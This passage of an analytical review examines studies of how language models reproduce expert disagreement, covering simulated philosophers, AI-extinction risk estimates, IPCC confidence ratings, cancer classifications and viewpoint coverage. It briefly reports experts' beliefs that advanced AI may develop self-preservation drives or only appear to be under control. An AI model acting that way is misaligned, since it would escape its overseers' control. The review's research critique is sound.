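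The researchers collected the profiles of 277 professional philosophers from the website PhilPeople, along with their recorded views on 100 questions, such as whether God exists and whether the mind is physical. The questions come from a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers. In each prompt, they described a philosopher's university, doctorate, areas of specialization and interests, then asked for that philosopher's position on one question. They scored the answers from 0 ("reject") through 0.5 ("agnostic") to 1 ("accept") and calculated the variance for each question.

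On this scale, a group split evenly between "accept" and "reject" has a variance of 0.25, and a group whose members all give the same answer has a variance of 0. The table gives the average variance across the questions. One of the seven models is a version of Llama 3.1 that Shi and Haupt trained further on philosophers' answers.

| Source | Answers available | Variance per question | Share of the philosophers' variance |
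|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 19.1% | 0.062 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.2% | 0.043 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0% | 0.042 | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 0.029 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 66.7% | 0.028 | 45% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 63.1% | 0.028 | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 0.027 | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.1% | 0.026 | 42% |

Every model's answers varied less than the philosophers'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave identical answers for all its simulated philosophers on ten questions, including one about cosmological fine-tuning (the apparent suitability of the universe for life). The size of the gap depends on how the researchers code the answers. Shi and Haupt report a variance of 0.071 for the philosophers and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models on their project page, a larger gap than in the paper.

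The comparison is less secure because the philosophers' figures rest on only 19.1% of the possible answers, or about 53 philosophers per question. Shi and Haupt suggest that philosophers skip questions outside their expertise. But philosophers may also be more likely to publish a view when they hold it firmly, which would mean fewer agnostics and a higher variance than in the profession as a whole. The models also answered for many philosophers whose own views are missing, so the two sets of answers don't cover the same people.

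Many of the models' answers are missing too, and it is unclear why. The software could read every reply from GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet these models have scores for fewer than half of the cases, possibly because the prompt allowed replies that name only one position. Suppose the analysis tracks the biological view of personal identity, and a model's replies have 40 philosophers accepting it and 60 accepting the psychological view. If the 60 replies don't mention the biological view, they may count as missing, and the remaining 40 all agree, so their variance is zero. Something similar could have happened with the philosophers' own answers, so the missing data could bias the comparison in either direction.

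All the models also ran at a temperature of 0, so each simulated philosopher gave only the most probable answer. Answers varied only because the profiles differed. If a model assigned a 55% probability to philosophers of mind being physicalists, it could answer "physicalism" for all of them.

This would reduce the variance even if the model were well informed. In the full survey, the strongest correlation that Shi and Haupt report between a philosopher's background and a position is 0.29, between specializing in metaphysics and a view called heavyweight realism. A correlation of that size explains about 8% of the variance in philosophers' answers, so the best possible guesses from that fact alone would have only that share of the real variance. Guesses based on several facts would vary more, but probably not as much as the 42% to 69% in the table. The models' answers vary less than the philosophers'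 but probably more than the profiles justify, so much of their variation likely doesn't match the real differences between philosophers.

The same reasoning applies to the questions that models answered worst. The average error was largest on immortality, arguments for theism and politics, and smallest on whether other minds exist. Shi and Haupt suggest that models struggle where personal conviction matters more than professional training, but most of the difference between arguments for theism and other minds comes from how much the philosophers disagreed. The variance of their answers was 0.17 on arguments for theism and 0.002 on other minds. Even a model that predicted the exact average position for every philosopher would have a typical error of about 0.41 on the first question and 0.04 on the second. The models' actual errors were 0.45 and 0.11.

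### Specialists who agree too much

The misplaced variety in the models' answers is easiest to see among specialists. Some philosophers hold that a person is a biological organism and survives as long as that organism does. GPT-5.1 attributed this view almost entirely to specialists in the philosophy of biology, with a correlation of 0.93 between the specialization and the view. In the four original models with enough answers to compare, simulated specialists in this field were on average 43 percentage points more likely to accept the view than other simulated philosophers.

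Real philosophers show no such pattern. In the sample of 277, the difference was 11.4 points and not statistically significant, but that test alone is weak evidence because fewer than five of these specialists had an answer. The survey of 1,785 philosophers is a much better check, and it also found no significant link. The models seem to have connected "biology" in the profile with "biological" in the answer, although philosophers of biology mostly study subjects such as evolution and classification.

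Some of the specialist patterns in the simulations reflect real differences. In the full survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorsed theism, about 61 percentage points more than other philosophers, and the models reproduced this difference. Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to favor Aristotle's account of practical reason in the full survey, but 69 points more likely in the simulations. Shi and Haupt list this as a possible invented effect because the small sample showed almost no difference, but the full survey suggests that the models exaggerated a real one.

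The models also failed to reproduce which views philosophers tend to hold together. For instance, philosophers who are physicalists about the mind tend to be atheists. Shi and Haupt calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions and compared the models' pattern with the philosophers'. A perfect match would score 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 0.156. Missing answers weaken this result considerably. If the gaps in the philosophers' answers fell at random, only about ten of the 277 would have answered both questions in a typical pair. With so few people, the philosophers' own correlations would be mostly noise, and even an excellent simulation would match them poorly. The researchers checked only the specialist effects against the survey of 1,785, not the variance or these correlations.

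### Training on philosophers' answers

Training on real philosophers' answers might help a model reproduce the spread better. Shi and Haupt tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, using DPO and 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers who took an earlier survey in 2009. They treated each philosopher's answer as preferred and its opposite as rejected. If a philosopher had accepted physicalism, for example, "accept physicalism" was the preferred answer and "reject physicalism" was the rejected one.

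Variance per question fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the trained model gave the same answer for every philosopher. Answers about whether conscious states are identical to brain states became uniform, but answers about the analytic-synthetic distinction (whether some statements are true solely because of what they mean) became much more varied.

At the same time, training made the correlations between questions more realistic by one measure. Shi and Haupt compared how often weak, moderate and strong correlations occurred among the philosophers and in the model, and found that training reduced the mismatch by 60%. But this measure ignores which questions are correlated, so a model that linked physicalism to theism as strongly as philosophers link it to atheism could still score well. Pair by pair, the match with the philosophers rose only from 0.064 to 0.083, so the structure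 improved much less than the 60% reduction suggests.

The loss of variance fits DPO's tendency to exaggerate the majority's preference. The 2009 data lacked explicit details of the philosophers' backgrounds, so the model may have had little information to explain why one philosopher accepted physicalism and another rejected it. The two answers would then look like conflicting preferences about the same question. Shi and Haupt mention a similar possibility, along with overfitting and a shortage of data, but their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

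The scoring may also have removed some variety. After training, the model answered "combination of views" 2,312 times, up from 686. Many philosophers take this position, but it was not a permitted option, so these answers were counted as failures and excluded from the analysis.

### Experts and the public

Simulations of the public also lose variety, with no sign that the loss is worse for experts. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated people with the World Values Survey and found that they kept only about 24% of the real standard deviation. Simulated philosophers kept 65% to 83%, calculated as the square root of the variance shares. The studies' questions and methods differ too much to show that models simulate philosophers better, but the comparison counts against the idea that the loss of variety is specific to expert opinion.

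Models also stereotype both the public and experts. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, post-trained models made the differences between groups of Americans look roughly twice as large as they really are, and the models here similarly exaggerated the differences between specialists. Because a philosopher's specialization usually predicts little about their views on a disputed question, more detailed profiles might increase stereotyping without making the simulated experts more accurate.

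The economists also rated their confidence in their answers, a measure that ordinary opinion polls rarely include. Economists who disagreed with one another were fairly unsure of their answers, while the models were more confident on average and agreed more with each other. A user who asks several assistants about a disputed economic proposition could easily mistake the models' agreement for a consensus among economists.

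Neither team asked a model directly what share of the experts holds each view, the method that worked best for public opinion. A model that votes "agree" with a confidence of 8 might still correctly estimate that only 40% of economists agree. The evidence so far shows that models reproduce expert disagreement poorly in their own verdicts and when simulating individuals, but it doesn't show whether they can estimate that disagreement accurately when asked.

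## What do models say about risks on which experts disagree?

People often act on what they read about a risk, so misplaced confidence can do more harm here than on most of the propositions economists vote on. Data on both experts and models exist for the risk that AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless.

### How widely the experts disagree

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In response to one version of a question about AI risk, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 5%, and the mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

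AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more. The median rose from 5% to 10% in a year, while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change in opinion may have been enough to double the median. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the organizers believe that staff at the leading AI companies are underrepresented.

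Estimates of AI risk also depend on which experts one asks. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median specialist put the chance at 12% and the median superforecaster at about 2%. For a 2023 follow-up, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

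Some of this disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from May and June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe on the tournament's scale by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous any given system would be and still give very different overall estimates. The definition of a catastrophe matters even more, since the same experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

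In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a survey of 111 AI experts to look for the beliefs behind such numbers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field describes two outlooks. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that others overstate the danger. Experts who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

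The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the literature on AI safety. This doesn't show that unfamiliarity makes people skeptical, because someone who finds a danger far-fetched has little reason to read about it. The two outlooks are also loosely defined, and they overlap. Field linked beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25, so one belief might explain as little as about 6% of the variation in another. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

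People's estimates can also change quickly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put almost the same question to 89 people at a Harvard event about Soares's book, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their version assumed that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer was in the 40–60% band before the event and in the 60–80% band about an hour later, and 35 people changed their answer. Some of the spread in any one-time survey probably arises because people don't hold their estimates firmly.

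### 241 models answer the researchers' question

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause from a list of four, and an explanation of up to 150 words. The models could not search the web. Kauk asked each one five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The table compares the models' averages at their default settings with the researchers' answers.

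| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The two columns are not quite comparable because each model's figure is an average of five answers, while each researcher answered only once. Averaging narrows the models' spread, and Kauk's data on repeated runs can be used to estimate roughly how much. In those data, about 54% of the variance in single answers came from differences between models and settings, and the other 46% from the same model giving different answers at the same setting. Correcting for the averaging raises the models' standard deviation from 4.6 to about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. The same figures imply that two answers from one model typically differ about two-thirds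 as much as answers from two different models.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. After adjusting for release date, developer's region, reasoning setting and other features, Kauk estimates that a typical model's answer rises from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Kauk uses price as a rough proxy for capability, but price also reflects a model's size and its developer's commercial strategy, so the result doesn't show that greater capability causes higher estimates.

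Newer models' risk estimates were no higher or lower overall than older models', but they varied less from model to model. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 for those released from then on. More reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened the intervals, mostly upwards. The upper end was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum reasoning than at the medium setting.

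In 88% of answers, the likely cause was loss of control over AI, and in 10% it was competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems. Kauk has no comparable figures for the researchers, so the agreement among the answers is hard to interpret.

### Is it a false consensus?

Kauk suggests that AI systems may convey a consensus about AI risk that humans do not have. The standard deviations measure two different things, though comparing them seems to support this suggestion. If 241 students each read the 2023 survey and wrote down the researchers' average answer, they would all write 16.2%, and the standard deviation of their answers would be zero. The students would have made no mistake, but their agreement would not show how divided the researchers were.

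Models would agree closely even if each had learned from only a small part of the survey. The average of *n* randomly chosen answers has a standard deviation of 23/√*n* points. For *n* = 25, this is 4.6 points, the same spread that Kauk found between models. So if each model averaged the opinions of 25 randomly chosen researchers, the models would agree with one another as closely as they do now. This argument is only about the spread, because their estimates would center on 16.2% rather than 10%. Models learn from far more than 25 opinions, and they learn from much of the same text, so we should expect models that summarize the literature to agree closely, whether or not they summarize it well.

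As with the economists' propositions, a user who asks several assistants could still mistake their agreement for expert consensus, and Kauk shows that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. But testing whether any single model is overconfident requires looking at how much doubt it expresses about its own answer.

### How much doubt each model expressed

Each model's 90% interval is a better measure of that doubt. Kauk plots the ends of these intervals and reports how reasoning changed them, so we can work out their typical values. Maximum reasoning raised the upper end by 2.7 percentage points and multiplied its odds by 1.14. An upper end of 28% fits both figures, because multiplying its odds of 0.389 by 1.14 gives 0.443, a probability of 30.7%. Turning reasoning off raised the lower end by 0.5 points and multiplied its odds by 1.24, which fits a lower end of about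 2%.

A typical model's interval therefore ran from about 2% to just under 30%, though this calculation is rough because the published changes are averages over 168 models. The interval is more than twice as wide as the middle 90% of the models' estimates, but only about 40% as wide as the middle 90% of the researchers' answers. So a single model's answer carried far more uncertainty than the agreement between models would suggest, but its interval did not cover the range of expert opinion. In the 2024 survey, 26% of researchers gave 25% or more, so a substantial minority would probably be above the interval's upper end.

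Whether the interval is too narrow depends on what it was supposed to contain. The prompt asked for bounds that the model was 90% confident contained "the probability". But no one can later measure the probability of a unique future event the way they could measure a chemical's melting point. The interval might represent the range of estimates that informed people give, in which case 2% to 28% leaves out too many of them. Or it might represent the range within which the model's own estimate could move as it learned more, in which case it could be reasonable. Kauk has no such intervals from the researchers, so the study can't show whether an individual researcher would have expressed more doubt than a model.

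The explanations may have told readers about the disagreement, but Kauk only counted keywords in them. Eighteen percent contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "researcher". This method can count explanations that don't mention disagreement, such as "researchers have not solved this problem", and miss ones that do, such as "estimates vary widely".

### One prompt and a well-known question

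Kauk used a single prompt in English, and wording can greatly affect the answers to questions like this one. According to Portfolio, researchers in the 2024 survey gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. If another wording moved all 241 models to 3% or to 25%, they would still agree with one another, and the study would have reported a very different "position" for AI systems. Asking more models can't reveal such an effect, because they all get the same prompt.

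The models' prompt also included a list that the researchers had not seen. After the survey's question, it gave the four possible causes of a catastrophe, with examples such as terrorists using AI to design pathogens and AI systems that only appear to be under control. Kauk took this list from a separate paper on AI risks. The study has no version of the prompt without the examples, so we can't tell whether they made a catastrophe seem more plausible.

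Another problem is that many of the models may have trained on both the question and the researchers' answers. The question is famous, and about 98% of the models came out in June 2024 or later, after the 2023 survey's results had appeared. Repeating the question word for word allows a direct comparison with the researchers, but it also makes it easier for a model to reproduce their answers from its training data.

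If the models had simply recalled the 2023 median, though, they would have given 5%, and their median was 10%. The 2024 survey does have a median of 10%, but it appeared in September 2026, when more than half of the models were already on the market. Other figures in the training data may have pulled the estimates above 5%, such as the 2023 survey's mean of 16.2% and estimates from well-known people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei. People who announce a number are probably more worried than those who never mention the subject.

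10% may also just be a natural figure to give for any danger that sounds serious but unlikely. Kauk could have checked this by asking the same models about other risks, preferably ones with very different published estimates. If the models put those at about 10% too, their answers would contain little information about AI. Kauk proposes testing whether the models' estimates change when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. That test would be more informative, but it would require training new models.

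Kauk also suggests that recent models may be starting to base their estimates on some knowledge of their own abilities. The higher estimates from expensive models and the wider intervals from newer ones would fit that idea, but Kauk says the data don't show it. Shared training data and similar post-training could explain the same patterns.

### Climate scientists' confidence ratings

Climate science allows a different kind of test, because its experts publish how sure they are of each finding. Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rate their *confidence* in a finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how much the experts agree.

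The IPCC expresses probability separately from confidence, using *likelihood* terms such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Its latest assessment uses both scales for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The "very likely" range is 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper. This means the IPCC gives the range a probability of at least 90% but has better grounds for the lower end than for the upper.

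In *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences with confidence ratings from three IPCC reports. They removed the ratings from 300 of the sentences and asked three models to supply them. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 47.0%, after being shown one example of each rating. Picking one of the four ratings at random would score 25%, and always answering "high" would score 33%. (The dataset has no "very low" sentences, because the reports contain hardly any.) Three volunteers with no scientific training scored 36.2%.

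The researchers also converted the ratings into numbers, from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high". The table shows the average number GPT-4 and the volunteers gave to sentences with each rating.

| IPCC rating | Correct number | GPT-4 | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

Lacombe and colleagues emphasize that all three models were overconfident about sentences with low and medium ratings. But GPT-4 was also underconfident about those rated "very high", and its average across all 300 sentences was only 0.08 too high. Its answers were bunched in the middle of the scale. For a sentence rated "low", any wrong answer counts as overconfidence, because there is no lower option. GPT-4 answered "low" only six times, and was right five times. The volunteers' answers were bunched in much the same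 way, so this is the pattern that guessing from limited knowledge produces in both people and models. Another model, Cohere's Command-XL, was overconfident overall, with an average about 0.7 too high.

Whatever the cause, if a model describes almost nothing as "low confidence", its users can't tell which climate findings rest on limited evidence.

The models may have memorized some of the correct answers. They were about twice as good at telling the ratings apart on the report published before GPT-3.5's training data ended as on the two published afterwards. The researchers see this as a strong sign of memorization, though they note that the reports also cover different subjects.

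### Newer models, longer reasoning and search

These models are now several generations old. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among those without web access, at 48.7%. This is only five sentences out of 300 better than GPT-4's best result in 2023, though they describe it as a marked improvement on GPT-3.5's 39.7%. A much smaller model they trained on the other 7,794 sentences scored 53.7%.

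With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the sentences come from public reports that print the rating right after each one, and the researchers don't describe any step to keep those reports out of the search. The model may have weighed the evidence better, or it may have looked up the answer. Looking it up is right for someone who wants to know what the IPCC concluded, but the score doesn't show how the model would handle a disputed finding that no official body has rated.

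The title refers to a test of whether longer reasoning helps, in which the researchers capped Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning at different lengths, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a little, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The model's average rating was 6% too high without reasoning and 21% too high at 384 tokens. These results come from a single model. They support the claim that more reasoning can make a model overconfident, but not that it always makes the answers worse.

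In Kauk's study, by contrast, models that reasoned more expressed greater doubt. Both results can be right, because the models judged other people's certainty in one task and reported their own in the other. So it isn't safe to assume that a "thinking" mode will make an assistant either more or less cautious about a disputed risk.

### Cancer risks and disputes between agencies

As a second test, Lacombe and colleagues used 1,053 classifications from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. IARC groups substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, from "carcinogenic to humans" through "probably", "possibly" and "not classifiable" to "probably not carcinogenic". Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right group 66.9% of the time without reasoning. With reasoning, its accuracy fell to 62.4% and its answers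 became more overconfident.

The 66.9% score is hard to judge because a model that always named the largest group would also be right fairly often. A more serious limitation is that the test measures agreement with one agency, the IARC. This is reasonable for the many substances on which the IARC's view is accepted, but not when official bodies contradict each other.

The weedkiller glyphosate is a well-known example of expert disagreement. In 2015, the IARC classified it as probably carcinogenic, and later that year the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. This test counts "probably carcinogenic" as correct and "probably not" as wrong, although each answer is close to the view of a major public agency. The score doesn't measure whether a model can tell a user that the two agencies disagree.

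Moderate drinking would be even harder to test this way. The IARC classifies alcoholic drinks as carcinogenic, but the main dispute among researchers, now decades old, is whether light drinking also protects the heart and, if so, whether the benefit outweighs the harm. A model could match the IARC's classification and still give a one-sided answer to someone who asks whether a glass of wine with dinner is bad for them.

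## Do written answers tell the reader that experts disagree?

Prose can tell a reader about disagreement even if the model reaches the same verdict every time. The assistants in Chandak and colleagues' study, for instance, usually discussed considerations on both sides of a medical dilemma before settling on one. Suppose three assistants answer a question about the chemical on which toxicologists split 60/30/10:

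- *A hedge:* "This chemical may be harmful, but the evidence is complex."
- *A list:* "Some toxicologists consider this chemical harmful because it caused tumors in rats. Others consider it safe because people receive far smaller doses, and others are undecided."
- *A breakdown:* "Sixty percent of toxicologists consider this chemical harmful because it caused tumors in rats. Thirty percent consider it safe because people receive far smaller doses, and 10% are undecided."

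The hedge signals doubt, but a reader can't tell from it whether toxicologists disagree or have barely studied the chemical. The list gives positions and reasons, but it would read the same if 95% of toxicologists were on one side. Only the breakdown shows how expert opinion is divided, though some users may not need it. Studies of written answers have focused on hedging and the number of positions covered, and few have measured whether answers give the correct share of experts for each position.

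### Do readers find their own view?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned Sorensen and colleagues' idea of an Overton-pluralistic answer into a score. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions about politics and personal values, such as whether the government should tighten gun control. Each participant wrote their own view on three of the questions and rated how well answers from eight models represented it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). Participants also voted on each other's statements.

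A program then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over the questions. A second score weights each viewpoint by the size of its group. On gun control, the program found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the largest group's viewpoint (61% of participants) and one small group's (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

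| | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| All eight models' answers combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| An answer that covers one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | – |
| An answer that covers only the largest viewpoint | – | 0.52 |

An answer covering one viewpoint scores 0.17, which implies about six viewpoints per question, so the average model covered a little more than two. Of the eight models, only DeepSeek V3 had a higher weighted score than an answer that satisfied only the largest group.

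The figures for small groups are unreliable because each question had only about 60 participants, so the figure for a viewpoint held by 5% of them is based on about three people's ratings. The rating question is also ambiguous. Someone who finds their view in one sentence out of six might say that the answer only partly represents it, which would lower the scores of answers that list many positions.

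The same ambiguity affects the automated version of the test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts the participants' ratings. Gemini's ranking of the models was close to the human one (a correlation of 0.88). But *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the automated judge estimates whether one user would feel that the whole answer represents them, so it often prefers an answer that takes one side to an answer that presents several. The researchers replaced this with a question about whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's. They had an interest in the change, since they were training models to present more perspectives, but the objection seems fair.

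An answer could get a perfect score and still give false balance, because the list about the chemical would score 1.0 on both versions of the measure if every toxicologist recognized their position in it.

Covering more views may not make an answer look more neutral, either. On the 15 questions that overlapped with an earlier study of political slant, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted to readers. The correlation was moderate (−0.41) and based on only seven models, so it could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead measures neutrality by whether people on both sides of an issue approve of the answer.

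None of this involves experts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions that need no specialized knowledge. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys research on how models represent people's differing preferences, and the four studies of coverage that met its criteria all used general populations. A similar test with toxicologists would show whether members of each camp recognize their position in an answer.

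### What goes missing from public debates

An answer can mention both sides and still leave out most of the reasons people give. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Argument Collapse*, using 195 debates in which the *New York Times* had invited several writers to respond to each question. They asked five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, the same questions several times. They then identified one representative main argument for each model and compared the five with the main arguments in 1,039 human essays.

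Their measure is the share of arguments that are *unique*, meaning that no other argument in a small sample from the same group substantially overlaps with them. The sample usually has five arguments, so that a debate with nine writers doesn't count as more repetitive just for having more people. If one of the nine writers' arguments overlaps with only one other, that other argument has a 50% chance of not being among the four sampled with it, so the first argument counts as half unique.

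Unique arguments made up 65.3% of those written by humans and 3.4% of those written by models. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made the same argument, while others wrote about religious purification or how standards of cleanliness differ between cultures.

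The gap probably overstates how much more varied people are than models. Editors who invite several writers to a debate presumably choose people who will say different things. Each model also contributed only one representative argument, so the 3.4% doesn't reflect any variety among a model's repeated answers. The measurement looks sound, as the model that judged overlap agreed with each of two researchers on 93% of a sample. The pattern also held in longer essays from the *Boston Review*, though the gap was smaller (78.6% against 18.4%).

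The models' supporting reasons were also less varied. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to repeat general, hedged reasons, while people more often give concrete ones. A model might write that "animal studies raise concerns" about the chemical, where a toxicologist would write that the tumors appeared only in male rats at the highest dose. A reader can check the concrete reason, and it helps explain why another toxicologist might be unconvinced.

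On debates with two clear sides, the models took a strong stance in 63.4% of their essays, compared with 76.1% for the human writers. The models were neutral or noncommittal in only 9.4%.

Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. A typical model's essays covered 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments, and all five models' essays together covered 73.9%. The combined essays included 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 67.8% of those made by a single writer. In a scientific dispute, an argument made by only one person could come from a crank or be the first sign of a real problem, so leaving it out might be harmless or serious.

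### Web search and the variety of claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested whether assistants give more varied answers when they first read documents, which give them access to more than they learned in training. They gave 27 models, released from late 2022 to 2025, 200 requests on each of 155 topics. For example, they asked for an essay about a historical event. They then split the responses into individual claims and grouped claims with the same meaning.

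They measure variety by the effective number of distinct claims, which is *e* raised to the power of the entropy (in nats). This number is 10 if a model makes ten claims equally often, and closer to 1 if it makes one of them most of the time. For the toxicologists' three positions, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, it is about 2.5.

Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, contrary to the common worry that variety is falling. But every model's claims were less varied than those on the first 40 pages of a Google search. Retrieving documents narrowed this gap but did not close it. Surprisingly, larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones.

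These results are more limited evidence about disagreement than they may seem, because the measure counts different claims whether or not they conflict. An answer with 20 uncontroversial facts about a chemical adds more variety than one with two opposing verdicts on its safety. The measure also doesn't check whether claims are true, so some of the smaller models' variety could be errors. The variety added by retrieval may not reach an individual reader either. Wright and colleagues shuffled the retrieved paragraphs, so different requests came with different text, and they measured variety over all the responses together. A user who reads one answer could still get the point of view of only one paragraph.

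### How models weigh the sources they have just read

When retrieved sources conflict, a model's answer depends on how much weight it gives each one. Schuster and colleagues found that models favor information from institutions, although repeating a less credible source can override this. Two newer studies suggest other ways a model might weigh evidence badly.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, saying that a person of a given rank thought a particular answer was right. In medicine, the ranks ran from first-year student to board-certified physician. Without the extra line, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly. When the line endorsed a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points if the source was a first-year student,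 9.3 if a chief resident and 35.6 if a physician. After the physician's wrong endorsement, the model also put more of its probability on a single option.

The researchers report a similar pattern across 11 open models, but on the mathematics questions, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 11 to 19 points higher with a wrong endorsement than with none. A wrong endorsement shouldn't help, so the baseline for that model is probably unreliable. The researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters, which can be sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

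Deferring to a physician is also reasonable when nothing else is known, but it is risky in a dispute because both sides have well-qualified members. If an assistant retrieves an article that quotes one professor of toxicology, it could adopt that professor's view because of the title, and the user would not learn that equally senior colleagues disagree. Mammen and colleagues did not test this directly, because their questions had settled answers and no prompt contained two experts who contradicted each other.

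*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests models on experimental results without expert opinions. Each test case has a hypothesis from biology, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell, and up to 16 results from related experiments. Some results support the hypothesis, some count against it and some are inconclusive. The model estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true, and the researchers compare this estimate with the result of an experiment withheld from the model.

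On average, the models' estimates rose after supporting results and fell after opposing ones, but they moved too far. For example, a result that doubles the odds should move an estimate from 50% to 67%, so a model that moves to 80% has overreacted. The order of the results also affected the estimates. In the drug experiments, the models gave too little weight to evidence about drugs that work the same way as the one in the hypothesis, and the untrained models gave too much to broad summaries that were only indirectly relevant.

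Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at ranking true hypotheses above false ones. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their average squared error was no better than that of a forecaster who always said 50%. The models worked from tables of experimental results rather than papers whose authors argue with one another, and they answered with a number. If they behave the same way when writing prose, an assistant's account of a dispute could depend on which paper it read last.

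### Too little hedging and too much

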